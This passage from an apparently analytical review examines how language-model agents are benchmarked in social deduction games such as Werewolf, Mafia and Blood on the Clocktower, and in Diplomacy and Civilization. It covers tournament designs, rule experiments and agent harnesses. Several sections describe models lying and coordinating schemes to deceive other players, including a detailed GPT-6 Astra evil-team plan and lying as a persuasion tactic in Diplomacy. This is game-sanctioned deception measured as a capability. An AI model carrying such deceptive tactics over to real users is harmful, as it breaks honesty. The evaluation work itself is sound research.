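Models can differ in skill without differing on any of these measures. A more convincing speech or a better lie shows up in the team's win rate but not in the length of the game.

### The mafia's advantage in Secret Mafia

Some versions of the game favour one side so strongly that a model's results depend mostly on its role. *MINDGAMES*, published in May 2026, reports on a 2025 competition that included Secret Mafia, where two mafia members face a doctor, a detective and two villagers. The organisers compared each agent's win rate in a role with its average across all four roles. Agents consistently won more often than their average when playing as mafia and tended to win less often in the other three roles.

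One competing team reported raising its agent's win rate as a villager from 16% to 60%, while the same agent won 88–96% of its games as mafia. Another reported improving its results ninefold as villagers and 2.5-fold as mafia. Several teams found that their models were reluctant to tell outright lies as mafia, so the mafia's advantage does not seem to require especially bold lying.

Part of the mafia's advantage comes from the number of players on each side. If the doctor saves nobody on the first night, three villagers remain against two mafia members, and one mistaken vote loses the village the game. The village in Game Arena can survive one mistaken vote. The mafia members also know each other, so they can coordinate from the first night, while the village has to begin by guessing.

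Errors during play may account for some of the rest. Of the 882 games in the final stage, 50.3% contained at least one error. Most errors were invalid moves, and 45 were attempts by the doctor to protect a player who was already dead. Games that ended early because of an error lasted fewer than three turns on average, compared with the usual 8 to 12. Four of the six players belong to the village, so if all agents made errors equally often, village players would make about two thirds of them.

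Errors affected the ranking too. The top agent among those running on small models made errors in only four of its 130 games, but other players made errors in 129 of them, and 61 ended because another player forfeited. The organisers therefore describe the Secret Mafia ranking as preliminary. As a rule of thumb for other competitions, they propose that a ranking mainly shows which agents cope with other agents' failures if more than about 30% of games contain errors and those games typically end before half their normal length.

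One team in the competition gave its agent a module for remembering and reasoning about earlier events, and the agent's win rate dropped from 25% to 16.7%. After the team trained the model on games played by a stronger model, the same design won 45% of its games. A model apparently has to learn to use such a module before benefiting from it.

### Patel's Blood on the Clocktower tournament

Blood on the Clocktower is similar to Werewolf but more complicated. A good team tries to find and execute the Demon, who leads a smaller evil team and kills a player each night. Every player has a role with its own power, and dead players can still talk. Some roles corrupt what others learn, so good players must allow for false information. The evil players know each other, so they can plan their lies together.

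Patel (2026), in *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, reports on 386 games between language models. Patel, a podcast host, spent about $20,000 on them, or about $52 a game. In each game, copies of one model made up the good team and copies of another made up the evil team. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, did best. It finished about 430 Elo points above Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February, which Patel says equates to winning about 92% of the games between them.

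That is a large improvement in seven months. Patel attributes it to better coherence over time, coordination and strategic reasoning, but the rating does not measure how much each contributed. The 386 games also included other models, so the size of the gap is less certain than its direction.

Individual games give a better idea of what the models can do. In one, GPT-6 Astra played the evil team against Claude Opus 5.5. The Demon, Harper, claimed to be the Investigator, a good role that receives hints about who is evil. Harper's teammate Alex was the Baron, whose power did not depend on staying alive. Alex privately suggested that Harper accuse him, explaining that he was expendable and that a good player with the role of Undertaker might later confirm he had been evil.

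Harper made the accusation, and the good team executed Alex. The Undertaker, who can learn an executed player's role, then correctly announced that Alex had been the Baron, but wrongly took this as proof that Harper's information was real. The good players came to believe that Harper was the Investigator. Harper became the most trusted player and kept killing good players at night until the evil team won.

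For the plan to work, Alex had to predict what a player on the other team would find out and what the other players would conclude from it. Two agents also had to follow the plan over several days. But Patel chose this game because it was impressive, so we can't infer from it how often GPT-6 Astra produces such schemes. Patel also saw limits in how current models reason and plan over long horizons. The ratings don't measure how serious these limits are, because they only compare the models with each other. A model can beat its predecessor 92% of the time and still plan badly compared with a good human player.

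Earlier Claude agents cooperated far less in the same game. In an informal experiment of a few dozen games with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, released in 2024 and 2025, the evil players knew who their teammates were but planned little together. For example, the Demon learns of three good roles that nobody holds, which evil players can safely claim. The Demon should share these roles with the team, but the Demons in these games did not.

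When the instructions told the evil players to share this kind of information, they did only that. The Spy, an evil player who learns everyone's role, recorded the roles in its notes but did not pass them on. Good players also had trouble. In one game, a player invented a rule, and three others cited it as a reason for their votes without checking it.

Models probably became somewhat better at conspiring between 2025 and late 2026, but the two sets of games are hard to compare. They used different harnesses and instructions, and one account describes typical play while the other describes highlights. Foaster's games from 2025 also already included coordinated schemes. In one of them, two Werewolves played by GPT-5 agreed at night whom to kill and which two villagers to set against each other the next day, and one of those villagers then accused the other as planned. The weak cooperation of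 the earlier agents may therefore reflect the Claude models of the time, or the way they were prompted, as much as language models in general.

### What teams of copies measure

Foaster and Patel both have one model play a whole team, so the team's result belongs to that model and credit doesn't have to be divided among teammates. This also makes differences between models easier to detect, because a better model improves the play in every seat on its side.

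Suppose that replacing one average villager with a better model raises the village's chance of winning from 50% to 53%, a gain of 21 Elo points. If the effects add up, replacing all six villagers raises the chance to 68%, a gain of about 131 points. Patel's gap of 430 points therefore can't be compared directly with Game Arena's range of 151, because Patel's is between whole teams and Game Arena's is between single players on mixed teams.

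Teaming a model with copies of itself doesn't test whether it can work with anyone else. Copies tend to reason alike, so an agent can predict its teammates by asking what it would do itself. This can help the team coordinate without much discussion, but the whole team may also fall for the same trick. A model that does well with copies of itself might do much worse with a weaker partner, or one with a different style.

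Using copies of one model for each team can also reveal which players are evil. Foaster noticed that models write in recognisable ways. Kimi-K2 often used capital letters and dramatic claims, while GPT-5 mini repeated itself from turn to turn. When one model plays all the good players and another plays all the evil ones, a good player who notices the difference in style can identify everyone's team, and could then find the Demon without weighing any evidence from the game. In a related case, Foaster's Grok 4 Werewolves defended each other with nearly identical arguments, and a village of Qwen3 agents caught them by pointing this out.

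In mixed teams, as in Game Arena, a model's style no longer indicates which side it is on. Mixed teams also more closely resemble situations in which agents from different companies have to work together. However, each result provides less evidence about each model, so researchers need many more games. They could use both designs in one tournament to check whether the models that win as teams of copies are also the ones that help a mixed team.

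### Mirrored games

Even with one model on each side, the roles may give one team an advantage. Clocktower Radio, a website that runs Blood on the Clocktower games between models, therefore has models play two games per match. According to its *How It Works*, the second game keeps the same roles but swaps the teams, so each model plays good once and evil once. If the roles strongly favour the good team, each model will probably win once, and the match will end in a tie. Swapping teams doesn't remove all the luck, because the two games diverge as soon as a player makes a different choice, and the program that runs the game still makes some decisions at random.

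The correction matters because the two teams don't win equally often. In an undated copy of the Clocktower Radio leaderboard, which has 27 entries and no GPT-6 model, the good team had won 931 of 1,560 games (60%). In 71 games, the players had executed the Saint, a good player whose execution normally means the evil team wins immediately. These executions could account for up to one in nine of the evil team's wins.

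Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro was first on the Clocktower Radio leaderboard with a rating of 1737, give or take 72 points. Kimi K2.6, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-5.4 and GLM 5.1 followed within 71 points, so it was unclear which of the eight was best. An earlier copy of the leaderboard had Kimi K2.6 four points ahead of MiMo-V2.5-Pro, after 34 matches for one and 26 for the other. The order reversed after more games, but the gap was well within the margin of error both times.

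Models with similar overall ratings can differ in how well they play each team. MiMo-V2.5-Pro won 83% of its games on the good team and 50% on the evil team. DeepSeek V4 Pro, rated 53 points lower, won 67% on the good team and 63% on the evil team. Choosing the best deceiver by evil-team win rate therefore gives a different answer than choosing by overall ranking.

The leaderboard also lists some models more than once, with different settings for how much they reason before answering. GPT-5 mini was rated 1386 on medium and 1213 on low, and Grok 4.1 Fast was rated 1561 with reasoning and 1422 without. But Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview was rated 93 points lower on medium than on low.

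Clocktower Radio's prompt requires players to consider several possible explanations of what has happened before they act. It reports that performance improved significantly across the board after this change, including for models that already reason on their own. Models must also condense their memories as the game goes on, to imitate how human players forget. Claude Opus 4.6 appears both here and in Patel's tournament, but under these conditions we can't use its results in one to infer where GPT-6 Astra would rank in the other.

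## Experiments that change the rules, the roles or the starting position

A tournament compares models under the same rules. Researchers can also keep the models the same and change one part of the game. If nothing else differs, that change explains any difference in the results, whereas a ranking alone cannot show why results differ.

### Game Arena's four rule sets

In pilot games for their Werewolf tournament, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues found that the usual rules strongly favoured the village. The Seer announced their role at once and the Doctor protected them every night, so the Werewolves could not kill the Seer, who reported one more player's role every day. The Werewolves' main hope was to kill the Doctor first, without knowing who that was.

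The researchers then compared four sets of rules. Gemini 3 Pro Preview filled all eight seats for 500 games under each.

| Rule set | Doctor may protect self | Doctor may protect the same player twice running | Tied vote | First speaker and voter | Village wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Yes | Yes | Removes one of the tied players at random | Random | 73.4% ± 3.9 |
| No self-protection | No | Yes | Removes one of the tied players at random | Random | 72.4% ± 3.9 |
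| Fixed order | No | Yes | Removes nobody | Fixed | 60.6% ± 4.3 |
| Balanced | No | No | Removes nobody | Rotates | 56.7% ± 4.3 |

Together the changes lowered the village's win rate by 16.7 percentage points, far more than chance could explain, but it is less clear which of them mattered. The ban on self-protection made a difference of one point, too small to distinguish from zero in 500 games. The largest drop, 11.8 points, came when the researchers changed the tie rule and the speaking and voting order together, so either change could be responsible. The tie rule could have hurt the village because a tie between a Werewolf and a villager used to give an even chance of removing the Werewolf, but now nobody is removed and the Werewolves get another night.

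At that stage the Doctor could still protect the Seer every night. The last change banned this and introduced the rotating order, and the village's win rate fell by 3.9 points, with a margin of error of about 6. So the rule aimed most directly at the Seer–Doctor strategy had no clear effect of its own, but the rotating order could have helped the village and hidden part of the effect. A more direct test would be to count how often the Seer announced early and survived under each rule set.

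"Balanced" also describes the game only as Gemini 3 Pro Preview plays it, and even then the village keeps a small advantage. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues acknowledge that win rates depend on the model used. If a model's Seers stay silent, its village would gain little from the Seer–Doctor strategy, so banning the strategy would lower the village's win rate less.

### Speaking together or in turn

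In *Communication Shapes Collective Inference in Self-Adapting LLM Societies*, Huang and Xiao (2026) isolated one rule, how players communicate, more cleanly. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 play Mafia, a close relative of Werewolf, in groups of 8 to 100, and analysed 7,416 games. Most of these games had no special roles apart from the mafia. In one version, all players wrote a statement at the same time and then read the others'. In another, they spoke in turn, and in a third, they only voted. In nearly all the comparisons, they reused the same role assignments, so luck in who got which role could not explain the differences.

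Mafia without talk also has an exact baseline. If m of the n living players are mafia, a random vote removes one with probability m/n. Huang and Xiao measured how far the real votes departed from this with a number θ:

ln(odds of removing a mafia member) = ln(odds under random voting) + θ

With 46 players, 5 of them mafia, θ was 0.62 higher when players wrote simultaneously than when they were silent, which multiplies the odds of a correct vote by about 1.9. This advantage builds up over as many as 23 votes, and the town won 70% of games when players wrote simultaneously, compared with 29% when they were silent.

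Simultaneous statements worked better than silence in all nine combinations of group size and mafia number that the researchers compared, while speaking in turn was clearly better than silence in only three. The first games suggest that simultaneous statements made the mafia easier to identify. When everyone wrote at once, 91% of citizens declared that they were citizens, but only 30% of the mafia did, so a missing declaration was a clue. The first vote removed a mafia member in 13 of 23 games, against 4.3 expected by chance. When players spoke in turn, the mafia could copy the declarations they had heard, and the first vote removed a mafia member in only 1 of 23 games.

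Players in Game Arena also speak in turn. A model that looks poor at finding liars there might do better if all players had to write their messages before reading each other's, although a Seer's information could make the format matter less.

### A player who wants to be voted out

In ordinary Werewolf, suspicious behaviour points to one hidden side, so a villager can do well by always voting for whoever looks most suspicious, without thinking about what anyone wants. *Triadic Werewolf* (Mittal, 2026) removed this shortcut by adding a Jester, who wins only if the others vote them out. A suspicious player may now be a Werewolf, whom the village should remove, or the Jester, whom it should leave alone. The Werewolves also have to avoid voting out the Jester, because everyone else loses if the Jester wins.

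Each game had six Villagers, a Doctor, two Werewolves and a Jester. Mittal left out the Seer, whose reliable information would have made suspicious behaviour less important. One model played all ten seats. In half the games, the Jester also received lessons that the model had written after earlier games. The table gives wins out of ten games.

| Model | Jester has lessons | Villagers | Werewolves | Jester |
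|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | No | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | No | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Yes | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | No | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Yes | 2 | 2 | 6 |

The Jester won 33 of the 60 games (55%) and the Werewolves only five. Mittal then replaced the Jester with another Villager and had GPT-4.1 play 11 games. The village won all of them, compared with 35% of matching games with a Jester. A second table gives 28% for what appears to be the same condition, but the difference is large either way.

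Mittal attributes the drop to a failure of theory of mind, but the Villagers' results don't establish that. Suppose careful Villagers correctly suspect the two Werewolves and the Jester but cannot tell the three apart. If they vote them out in random order, the Jester comes last one time in three, so they would win about 33% of games, ignoring deaths at night. GPT-4.1's Villagers won close to that share. The roles seem to have been hard to distinguish. When DeepSeek-V3.1 read the finished games and guessed the roles, it identified the Jester 25% of the time, no better than a random choice among the four roles.

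The Werewolves' votes are better evidence, because Werewolves know who their partner is. Other players' average suspicion of Werewolves and Jesters was between 0.65 and 0.81 on a 0-to-1 scale, compared with 0.22 to 0.51 for Villagers and Doctors. A Werewolf could therefore infer that a heavily suspected player who was not its partner was probably the Jester. The prompts also warned Werewolves not to vote someone out just for looking suspicious. GPT-4.1's Werewolves still voted out the Jester on the first day in 13 of 20 games. In six more, they killed the Jester at night and the village won. Mittal also counts these six games as self-sabotage, but that is more debatable, because killing the Jester removes one way for the Werewolves to lose.

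The effect of the lessons is uncertain. DeepSeek-V3.1's Jester went from three wins to seven, but a gap that large between two sets of ten games could easily be chance. GPT-4.1's Jester went from seven wins to six. The Jester always had the same player name in those games, so Mittal reran GPT-4.1 with shuffled roles and about 30 games per condition. The lessons then raised the Jester's win rate from 62.5% to 93.3%. Mittal thinks the lessons helped more once the model could not rely on names, but the earlier drop of one win in ten games could be chance alone.

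### Games reduced to one decision

Researchers can also remove most of a game and study the rest. *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* (Costa and Vicente, 2025) reduces Mafia to one mafia member, one detective and two villagers. In every game, the mafia member kills a villager during the night and the detective learns who did it. The three survivors then talk for two rounds and vote, so the result depends mainly on whether the remaining villager believes the detective or the mafia member.

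The researchers ran 14,000 games with ten models and fitted a formula for p, the mafia's chance of winning:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = v × (m − d)

Here m measures how well the mafia's model deceives, d how well the detective's model conveys its information, and v how strongly the villager's model responds to the difference between the two. If v is zero, the villager is guessing and p is 50%. If d exceeds m by 0.5 and v is 2, the right-hand side is −1 and p is 27%.

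Grok 3 Mini was the best villager, voting correctly 85.7% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4 voted correctly 50.6% of the time, about the same as tossing a coin. As detective, GPT-5 Mini revealed what it knew in the first round in 99.8% of games, whereas Llama 3.1 8B went 69.9% of games without ever revealing its role. In a full game of Werewolf, poor voting and a detective who stays silent would both show up only as a low win rate for the village.

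Costa and Vicente report that the formula's error on unseen combinations of models was 76.6% lower than the error from always predicting 50%. That baseline is easy to beat because the mafia won only 35.4% of games overall. By their figures, always predicting 35.4% would have reduced the error by about 68%. The formula's error is roughly a quarter lower than the error from this simple guess, so the three numbers per model leave a good deal unexplained. The small game also leaves out choosing whom to kill, working with a partner and changing one's mind over several days.

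In the Impostor Game, three of four players receive the same secret word and the fourth receives a related one. The players describe their words and then vote on who is the impostor. *Who's the Impostor?* (Fu, 2025) covers 90,720 games with nine models and five modes of play. Impostors won between 27.8% and 69.0% of games, depending on the model.

Fu also treated the votes as a network and found that players near its centre belonged to more effective voting coalitions (a correlation of about 0.87). This does not show that a central position causes influence, because Fu did not assign players to the centre, and a player whom others tend to follow will end up there. Fu did assign speaking order at random, so its effect is easier to interpret. Speaking in the middle or late lowered an impostor's chance of winning by 1.11 percentage points (95% interval 0.55 to 1.64), a small effect that took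 tens of thousands of games to measure. "Team-aware" agents did worse than "team-blind" agents, despite having more information.

### Replaying a fixed position

Full games are expensive and noisy, particularly in Diplomacy. In their Diplomacy study, presented at the AAAI-26 conference, Duffy and colleagues therefore also replayed single moments. Their method, "critical state analysis", restores a saved position, changes something such as an instruction, and plays one phase of the game 30 to 120 times. This takes about one eightieth of the text processing needed for the same number of full games. A test with 120 replays cost less than $10.

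Replay also removes much of the noise, because every run starts with the same armies, relationships and history, and only later events can differ. In two full games, an early accident may ruin France in one and not the other, and by 1920 the boards have little in common. A difference in the results may then have nothing to do with the instruction being tested.

Duffy and colleagues tested persuasion with models from 2025 by setting up a position in spring 1920 in which all six other powers regarded Turkey as an enemy. They told Turkey to improve those relationships by a particular method. Each of three models played Turkey in 20 trials per method, and Mistral-Small played the other six powers. In each trial, they counted how many powers stopped calling Turkey an enemy after one phase of negotiation. Lying, which worked 11% of the time, and sincere apologies did better than appeals to reason,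 fairness or empathy, which rarely worked. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 were the most persuasive, while GPT-4.1-mini had almost no success with these methods.

But a power that stops calling Turkey an enemy may still attack it on the next move, and one phase is too short to show whether a lie makes other powers trust Turkey less later. The result also comes from one unusual position, with one model as the target. If a method works about half the time, 120 replays measure its success rate in that position to within 9 percentage points. More replays would narrow that margin but wouldn't show what would happen elsewhere. Duffy and colleagues sensibly used replays to improve their prompts as well, then checked the prompts in full games.

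Language models can act differently each time the same position is replayed. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy*, tested whether a speaker's style affects the other players in seven-player Werewolf. They saved 30 games at the start of each day and replayed the days 4,335 times. To vary the style, they rewrote one player's messages in simpler, more complex or more polite language while trying to keep the content the same. A DeepSeek model played every role.

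When the researchers replayed a day without rewriting anything, 14.2% of the other players' votes still changed. Without these control replays, they might have mistaken that variation for an effect of style. Compared with a neutral paraphrase, simpler language changed another 4.2% of votes and more complex language another 3.9%. Neither result was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for running 15 tests, and the other players' trust in the speaker hardly changed.

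Changing only one thing was difficult here too. Two of the researchers checked a sample of the polite rewrites and agreed that only 8% of the indirect ones had kept the original meaning. If indirect messages had changed the votes, the change in meaning might have been as much the cause as the change in politeness.

### How far a result carries over

These experiments can identify causes, but often only within one version of a game. The effect of speaking order, for example, varied between games. In Costa and Vicente's small Mafia game, speaking last raised the mafia's win rate by 6.0 points and the detective's by 7.1. In the Impostor Game, speaking later slightly hurt the impostor. In Huang and Xiao's games with turn-taking, the group voted out the day's first speaker 1.66 times as often as chance would predict.

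Differences in the rules may explain the disagreement. A mafia member who speaks last can answer the detective without facing a reply. An impostor who speaks late has heard more clues, but the others can also compare the impostor's description with several earlier ones. A finding that speaking last helps therefore applies to the particular game tested, and a tournament has to rotate or randomise the speaking order even if the effect was small in another game.

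Two versions of the same word game can also make the minority role look easier or harder. *SocialGym* (2026) includes Undercover, which resembles the Impostor Game except that players must also work out whether their own word is the minority one. No model was strong in the minority role, and strong majority teams put 90–98% of their first-round votes on a minority player, compared with 40% by chance. In the Impostor Game, Fu's most successful impostors won 69% of their games. The two studies also used different models and group sizes, so their results don't show which difference made the minority role harder in Undercover.

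Results can change even when the model and most of the rules stay the same. Huang and Xiao's agents seemed to benefit from reading eight statements a day in games with 46 players, but with 70 players, agents that read eight statements a day were worse at finding the mafia than silent agents.

Experience also affects the results. After each game, the agents rewrote private notes for the next one. Within three games, the share of citizens who declared their role fell from 91% to 21%, and the most useful clue on the first day became weaker. In a later test with 16 players, the town won 31 of 40 games when the agents had no notes, and most groups did clearly worse with notes built up over 60 games. An experiment that stopped after the first game would have overestimated how well experienced agents find the mafia.

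A result is more likely to generalize if it holds when the model and the rules change. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues checked this in part by varying the openings in chess, but they tested the balance of Werewolf with only one model. Repeating that test with GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.5 in every seat would take 2,000 games per model, far fewer than the 31,472 in the tournament.

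## Comparisons of agent designs in Civilization

Researchers can also keep the game the same and change the agent. Two agents that run on the same model may see different parts of the map, divide the work differently or remember different things, and comparing them shows how much these differences matter. Civilization is a demanding test of such designs because an agent that gives every order itself soon has more cities and units than it can track.

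### CivRealm

*CivRealm* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) connects Freeciv to language-model agents and to reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error from a reward. Besides the full game, it has ten types of mini-games about developing cities, fighting battles or negotiating, with 10,000 versions of each.

The reinforcement learning program solved a few mini-games about 90% of the time but did poorly when rewards came late. In the full game, after more than two million training steps, it had mainly learned to raise its score by producing units. Founding more cities would have been better in the long run, but it reduces the population at first, which lowers the score.

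The language-model agents ran on GPT-3.5-turbo. In the simpler design, BaseLang, a separate copy of the model controlled each unit and saw only the 5×5 square of tiles around it. Mastaba added an advisor that surveyed the whole empire every turn and sent suggestions to the other copies, which also saw a wider 15×15 area in condensed form. Each design played 50 games, five on each of ten maps.

Mastaba grew much faster than BaseLang. In the games that Qi and colleagues illustrate, Mastaba had explored and settled more land by turn 113 than BaseLang had by turn 210. But it still expanded only moderately and failed to defend itself against pirates. Freeciv sends pirates once a player's score passes a threshold, so Mastaba's faster growth brought them earlier, and BaseLang sometimes survived longer despite playing worse.

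Qi and colleagues conclude that agents need a hierarchy to handle a game this complex. That may be right, but Mastaba had both an advisor and a wider view, so the comparison does not show which of them helped.

### CivAgent

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Player*, gave the model a smaller role. Their agent, CivAgent, acts mainly as a diplomat in Unciv, an open-source remake of Civilization V. Every five turns it can take up to three actions from a list of nine, such as declaring war, proposing a research agreement or inviting another player to attack a common enemy. Two of the nine actions are economic and let it choose a technology or set the balance between military and economic production. The game's scripted AI moves the units. The researchers also made conquest the only way to win and let players make peace one turn after declaring war, instead of ten.

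Four versions of CivAgent, all running on GPT-3.5-turbo, played 50 games against each other, with a limit of 250 turns.

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Single prompt | 17.6 |
| Decision split into steps | 18.2 |
| Steps and a simulator | 24.9 |
| Steps, a simulator and lessons from earlier play | 39.2 |

The simulator plays the game forward so the agent can compare the likely results of its options. The scores add up to 99.9, so each score is probably one version's percentage share of the four players' total strength.

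The full version was clearly the best of the four, but no human or scripted player took part in these games, so all four could be worse than Unciv's ordinary AI. The simulator also uses the scripted AI's rules to play out future turns, so some of the improvement may come from those rules and not from better planning by the model.

Human experts took part in two mini-games, on negotiation and deception, which also used newer or smaller models such as GPT-4 and Llama3-8B. When buying from the same five models, the experts captured about 83% of the range between the two sides' limits, and GPT-4 captured about 67%. This is useful evidence about bargaining, but it does not show how well CivAgent plays Unciv.

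### Vox Deorum

*Vox Deorum* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) supplied the missing baseline. Its system runs on Civilization V with Vox Populi, a volunteer-made modification that greatly improves the game's AI. The system replaces the part of that AI that sets strategy and keeps the part that carries it out. *Terra Nova* notes that Amato and Shani's earlier program for Civilization IV had a similar division, with a pre-programmed controller to carry out the strategy.

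After each of its turns, the model reads a text report on the players, cities, armies, recent events and progress towards each kind of victory. It also sees its previous decision and the reason it gave. It then chooses which kind of victory to aim for, the next technology and the next policy (a lasting bonus unlocked with culture). It can also adjust 26 values that shape diplomacy, such as boldness and loyalty, and switch on named economic and military strategies.

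The built-in AI moves the units, picks targets and decides what each city builds. The named strategies change its numerical weights. "LosingMoney", for example, makes it less likely to expand the army and more likely to construct buildings that earn money. In the later version that Chen and colleagues used for their 2026 benchmark, the language model sets 34 of these weights directly, including those for offence, expansion and gold.

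The 2025 study by Chen and colleagues covered 2,327 complete games with four players each. The built-in AI controlled three of the players in every game. The fourth took its strategy from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B in 983 games, from the Chinese model GLM-4.6 in 425, and from the built-in AI in 919. Adjusted for the civilization each player received, GPT-OSS-120B's win rate was 2.7 percentage points below the built-in AI's, and GLM-4.6's was 1.6 points below. Neither difference was statistically significant. Both models had slightly higher scores than the built-in AI, but these differences were also within the margin of error.

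The tie is only approximate, because the reported significance levels imply 95% ranges of about −6.5 to +1.2 points for GPT-OSS-120B and −6.7 to +3.5 for GLM-4.6. Neither model was much better than the built-in AI at setting strategy, but either could have been several points worse. The player's civilization had a much larger effect. Playing as Songhai raised the win rate by 31.7 points, and playing as Babylon lowered it by 19.0.

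### What the split measures and what it hides

The way the models played suggests that strategy matters, although a tie could also mean that the built-in AI does all the important work. The share of turns in which GPT-OSS-120B aimed for conquest was 44 percentage points higher than the built-in AI's, and its rate of conquest victories was 31.5 points higher. The same program moved the units in both cases, so the difference came from the model's choices. Strategy also appeared to matter in the 2026 benchmark, where an agent that chose technologies and policies at random and left the other settings at their baseline did much worse than the built-in AI.

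The main advantage of this design is that it keeps the handling of units constant, so a model with good plans does not lose because it cannot move an archer. A game with GPT-OSS-120B also cost less than a dollar, which made hundreds of games affordable. By contrast, the agents that Andrews and colleagues tested in Civilization VI give the orders themselves, through 76 tools, and need thousands of tool calls to finish a game.

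The built-in AI may handle units well enough to rescue a weak strategy, but it may also spoil a good one. The model cannot declare war or propose a treaty itself. It can only make the AI more or less likely to do so, and the AI may then start a war before the model has prepared for it.

A model may also do badly because it misunderstands the controls. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to know what an offence weight of 75 will do, so their benchmark partly measures how well a model learns to use the settings.

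The split also makes changes of strategy easy to count, but the counts are harder to interpret. The built-in AI changed strategy 51.6 times per 100 turns, GPT-OSS-120B 34.0 times and GLM-4.6 13.9 times. Chen and colleagues describe the models as stubborn, but the built-in AI changed strategy about every two turns, which makes it a poor standard for good planning. More worryingly, they report that models sometimes switched to "WinningWars", a strategy for pressing an advantage, when they were losing, although they were prompted to avoid wishful thinking. The researchers do not say how often this happened.

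### SAGA

*SAGA* returns to Freeciv and to models that control individual units and cities. Its design divides the work among several copies of one model, with different instructions for each:

- Ordinary software turns map coordinates into sentences. A group of settlers might read that the nearest friendly city, Rome, is seven tiles to the south.
- A planner starts from a short summary of the empire and looks up details about cities, armies or technology when it needs them. It writes separate plans for different areas of the game.
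- Six kinds of controllers, for technology, government, diplomacy, cities, civilian units and military units, turn the plans into actions.
- Every six turns, or sooner in an emergency, one copy reviews progress and another sets new goals, such as producing three settlers and two granaries within ten turns.
- After a game, another copy writes a report on which decisions led to success or failure. Before the next game, the agent draws lessons from up to four of these reports.

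SAGA's separate plans address a common failure, in which an agent focuses on an approaching army and its cities build only soldiers. SAGA can change its military plan while its cities keep building granaries.

The researchers compared SAGA with five other designs, all running on Doubao-Seed-1.8, a model from the Chinese company ByteDance. Most came from other games, so they rebuilt all five with the same controllers and changed only the planner. Each design played ten games of up to 150 turns on one map, with no lessons carried over from earlier games. The table gives averages and standard deviations, and counts text in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

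| Design | How it plans | Score | Buildings | Tokens read | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGA | Separate plans and short-term goals | 60.7 ± 14.0 | 16.3 ± 10.5 | 258,000 | 109,000 |
| CoS | Summaries of recent turns | 47.8 ± 20.3 | 7.5 ± 5.6 | 132,000 | 149,000 |
| HIMA | Three advisors and a coordinator | 43.7 ± 22.3 | 3.2 ± 2.3 | 168,000 | 219,000 |
| Optimus-2 | A queue of goals | 41.5 ± 10.1 | 1.9 ± 1.8 | 246,000 | 66,000 |
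| Mastaba | One advisor with a brief overview | 39.0 ± 14.2 | 2.3 ± 2.6 | 14,000 | 62,000 |
| EpicStar | Memories of similar situations | 35.4 ± 21.5 | 4.1 ± 5.2 | 213,000 | 58,000 |

SAGA had the highest average score, but its leads over CoS and HIMA were not statistically significant. If SAGA and CoS were equally good, a difference this large would still appear about 6% of the time. SAGA's lead in buildings, however, was significant against all five designs. Buildings are a long-term investment, so this fits the claim that separate plans protect such investments from emergencies. But the games stopped at turn 150 and were compared by score, not victories, so the results do not show whether the extra buildings would have helped SAGA win.

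SAGA also used a reported 27% fewer output tokens than CoS. Three of the other designs produced fewer output tokens than SAGA, and SAGA used more input tokens than any of them. In total, SAGA used about 31% more tokens than CoS. Output tokens usually cost more than input tokens, so SAGA could still be cheaper to run than CoS, depending on the prices.

Removing parts of SAGA gives some idea of why it worked. Its average score fell to 45.3 without the sentences about the map, and to 30.9, below all five rival designs, without the ability to look up details. Without the regular goals, it scored 45.1 and researched fewer than half as many technologies as the full version, apparently because it kept abandoning projects.

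These tests support the design, but the comparison with its rivals is imperfect. SAGA's instructions contain strategic advice written by people, so some of its lead may come from that advice rather than from the division of labour. The rebuilt versions of its rivals may also be weaker than the originals. CoS, for example, kept one summary of recent play instead of five.

Lessons from earlier games seemed to help most designs. When the researchers added the same learning system to all six, SAGA's score rose from 57 in the first game to 90 in the fifth, HIMA's from 31 to 81, and CoS's from 35 to 80, while EpicStar's fell from 23 to 17. Scores varied so much between games that the final ranking means little. SAGA also improved between its first and fifth games on each of four maps, and the researchers conclude that its lessons transfer to different maps. But each series was apparently played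 on one map, so the agent may partly have learned about that map. A better test would have the agent learn on one map and play on another.

### A result belongs to the model and its harness

The SAGA researchers also repeated part of the comparison with GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model, using five games per design.

| Average score | CoS | HIMA | SAGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 47.8 | 43.7 | 60.7 |
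| GPT-4o-mini | 28.8 | 27.4 | 51.2 |

The gap between GPT-4o-mini and the stronger model was 19 points in CoS and 9.5 in SAGA, although both figures are rough because there were so few games. GPT-4o-mini in SAGA did about as well as the stronger model in CoS, so those two results alone could make the models look equally good at Civilization.

A good harness can't make up for everything a model lacks. On a map with little fertile land, GPT-4o-mini played five games in a row with SAGA's learning system and scored 31, 37, 61, 37 and 35. In the last two games it built too many soldiers and neglected research. The reports after each game described the problem and included sound advice for correcting it, but the model did not reliably follow that advice.

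Changing the harness can reverse the order of two models. In their 2026 benchmark, Chen and colleagues tested each model with the full game report and with summaries written by a weaker model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated above Kimi-K2.5 with the full report and below it with the summaries. Chen and colleagues therefore rate each combination of model and set-up separately.

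## Estimating who is winning in Civilization V

An eight-player game of Civilization V can last hundreds of turns, but it produces only one winner. The other seven players all get the same result, whether they nearly won or fell behind early. An average player wins one game in eight, so over 28 games it would win between one and seven about 96% of the time, and a model would have to win none or at least eight to stand out.

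The unrelated CivBench for Civilization VI has the same problem. Andrews and colleagues recorded three wins in 23 games. Claude Opus 4.6 won two of eight games, Gemini 3.1 Pro one of six, and GPT-5.4 none of eight, while Kimi K2.5 lost its only game. If the four models were equally good, results at least this uneven would occur about half the time.

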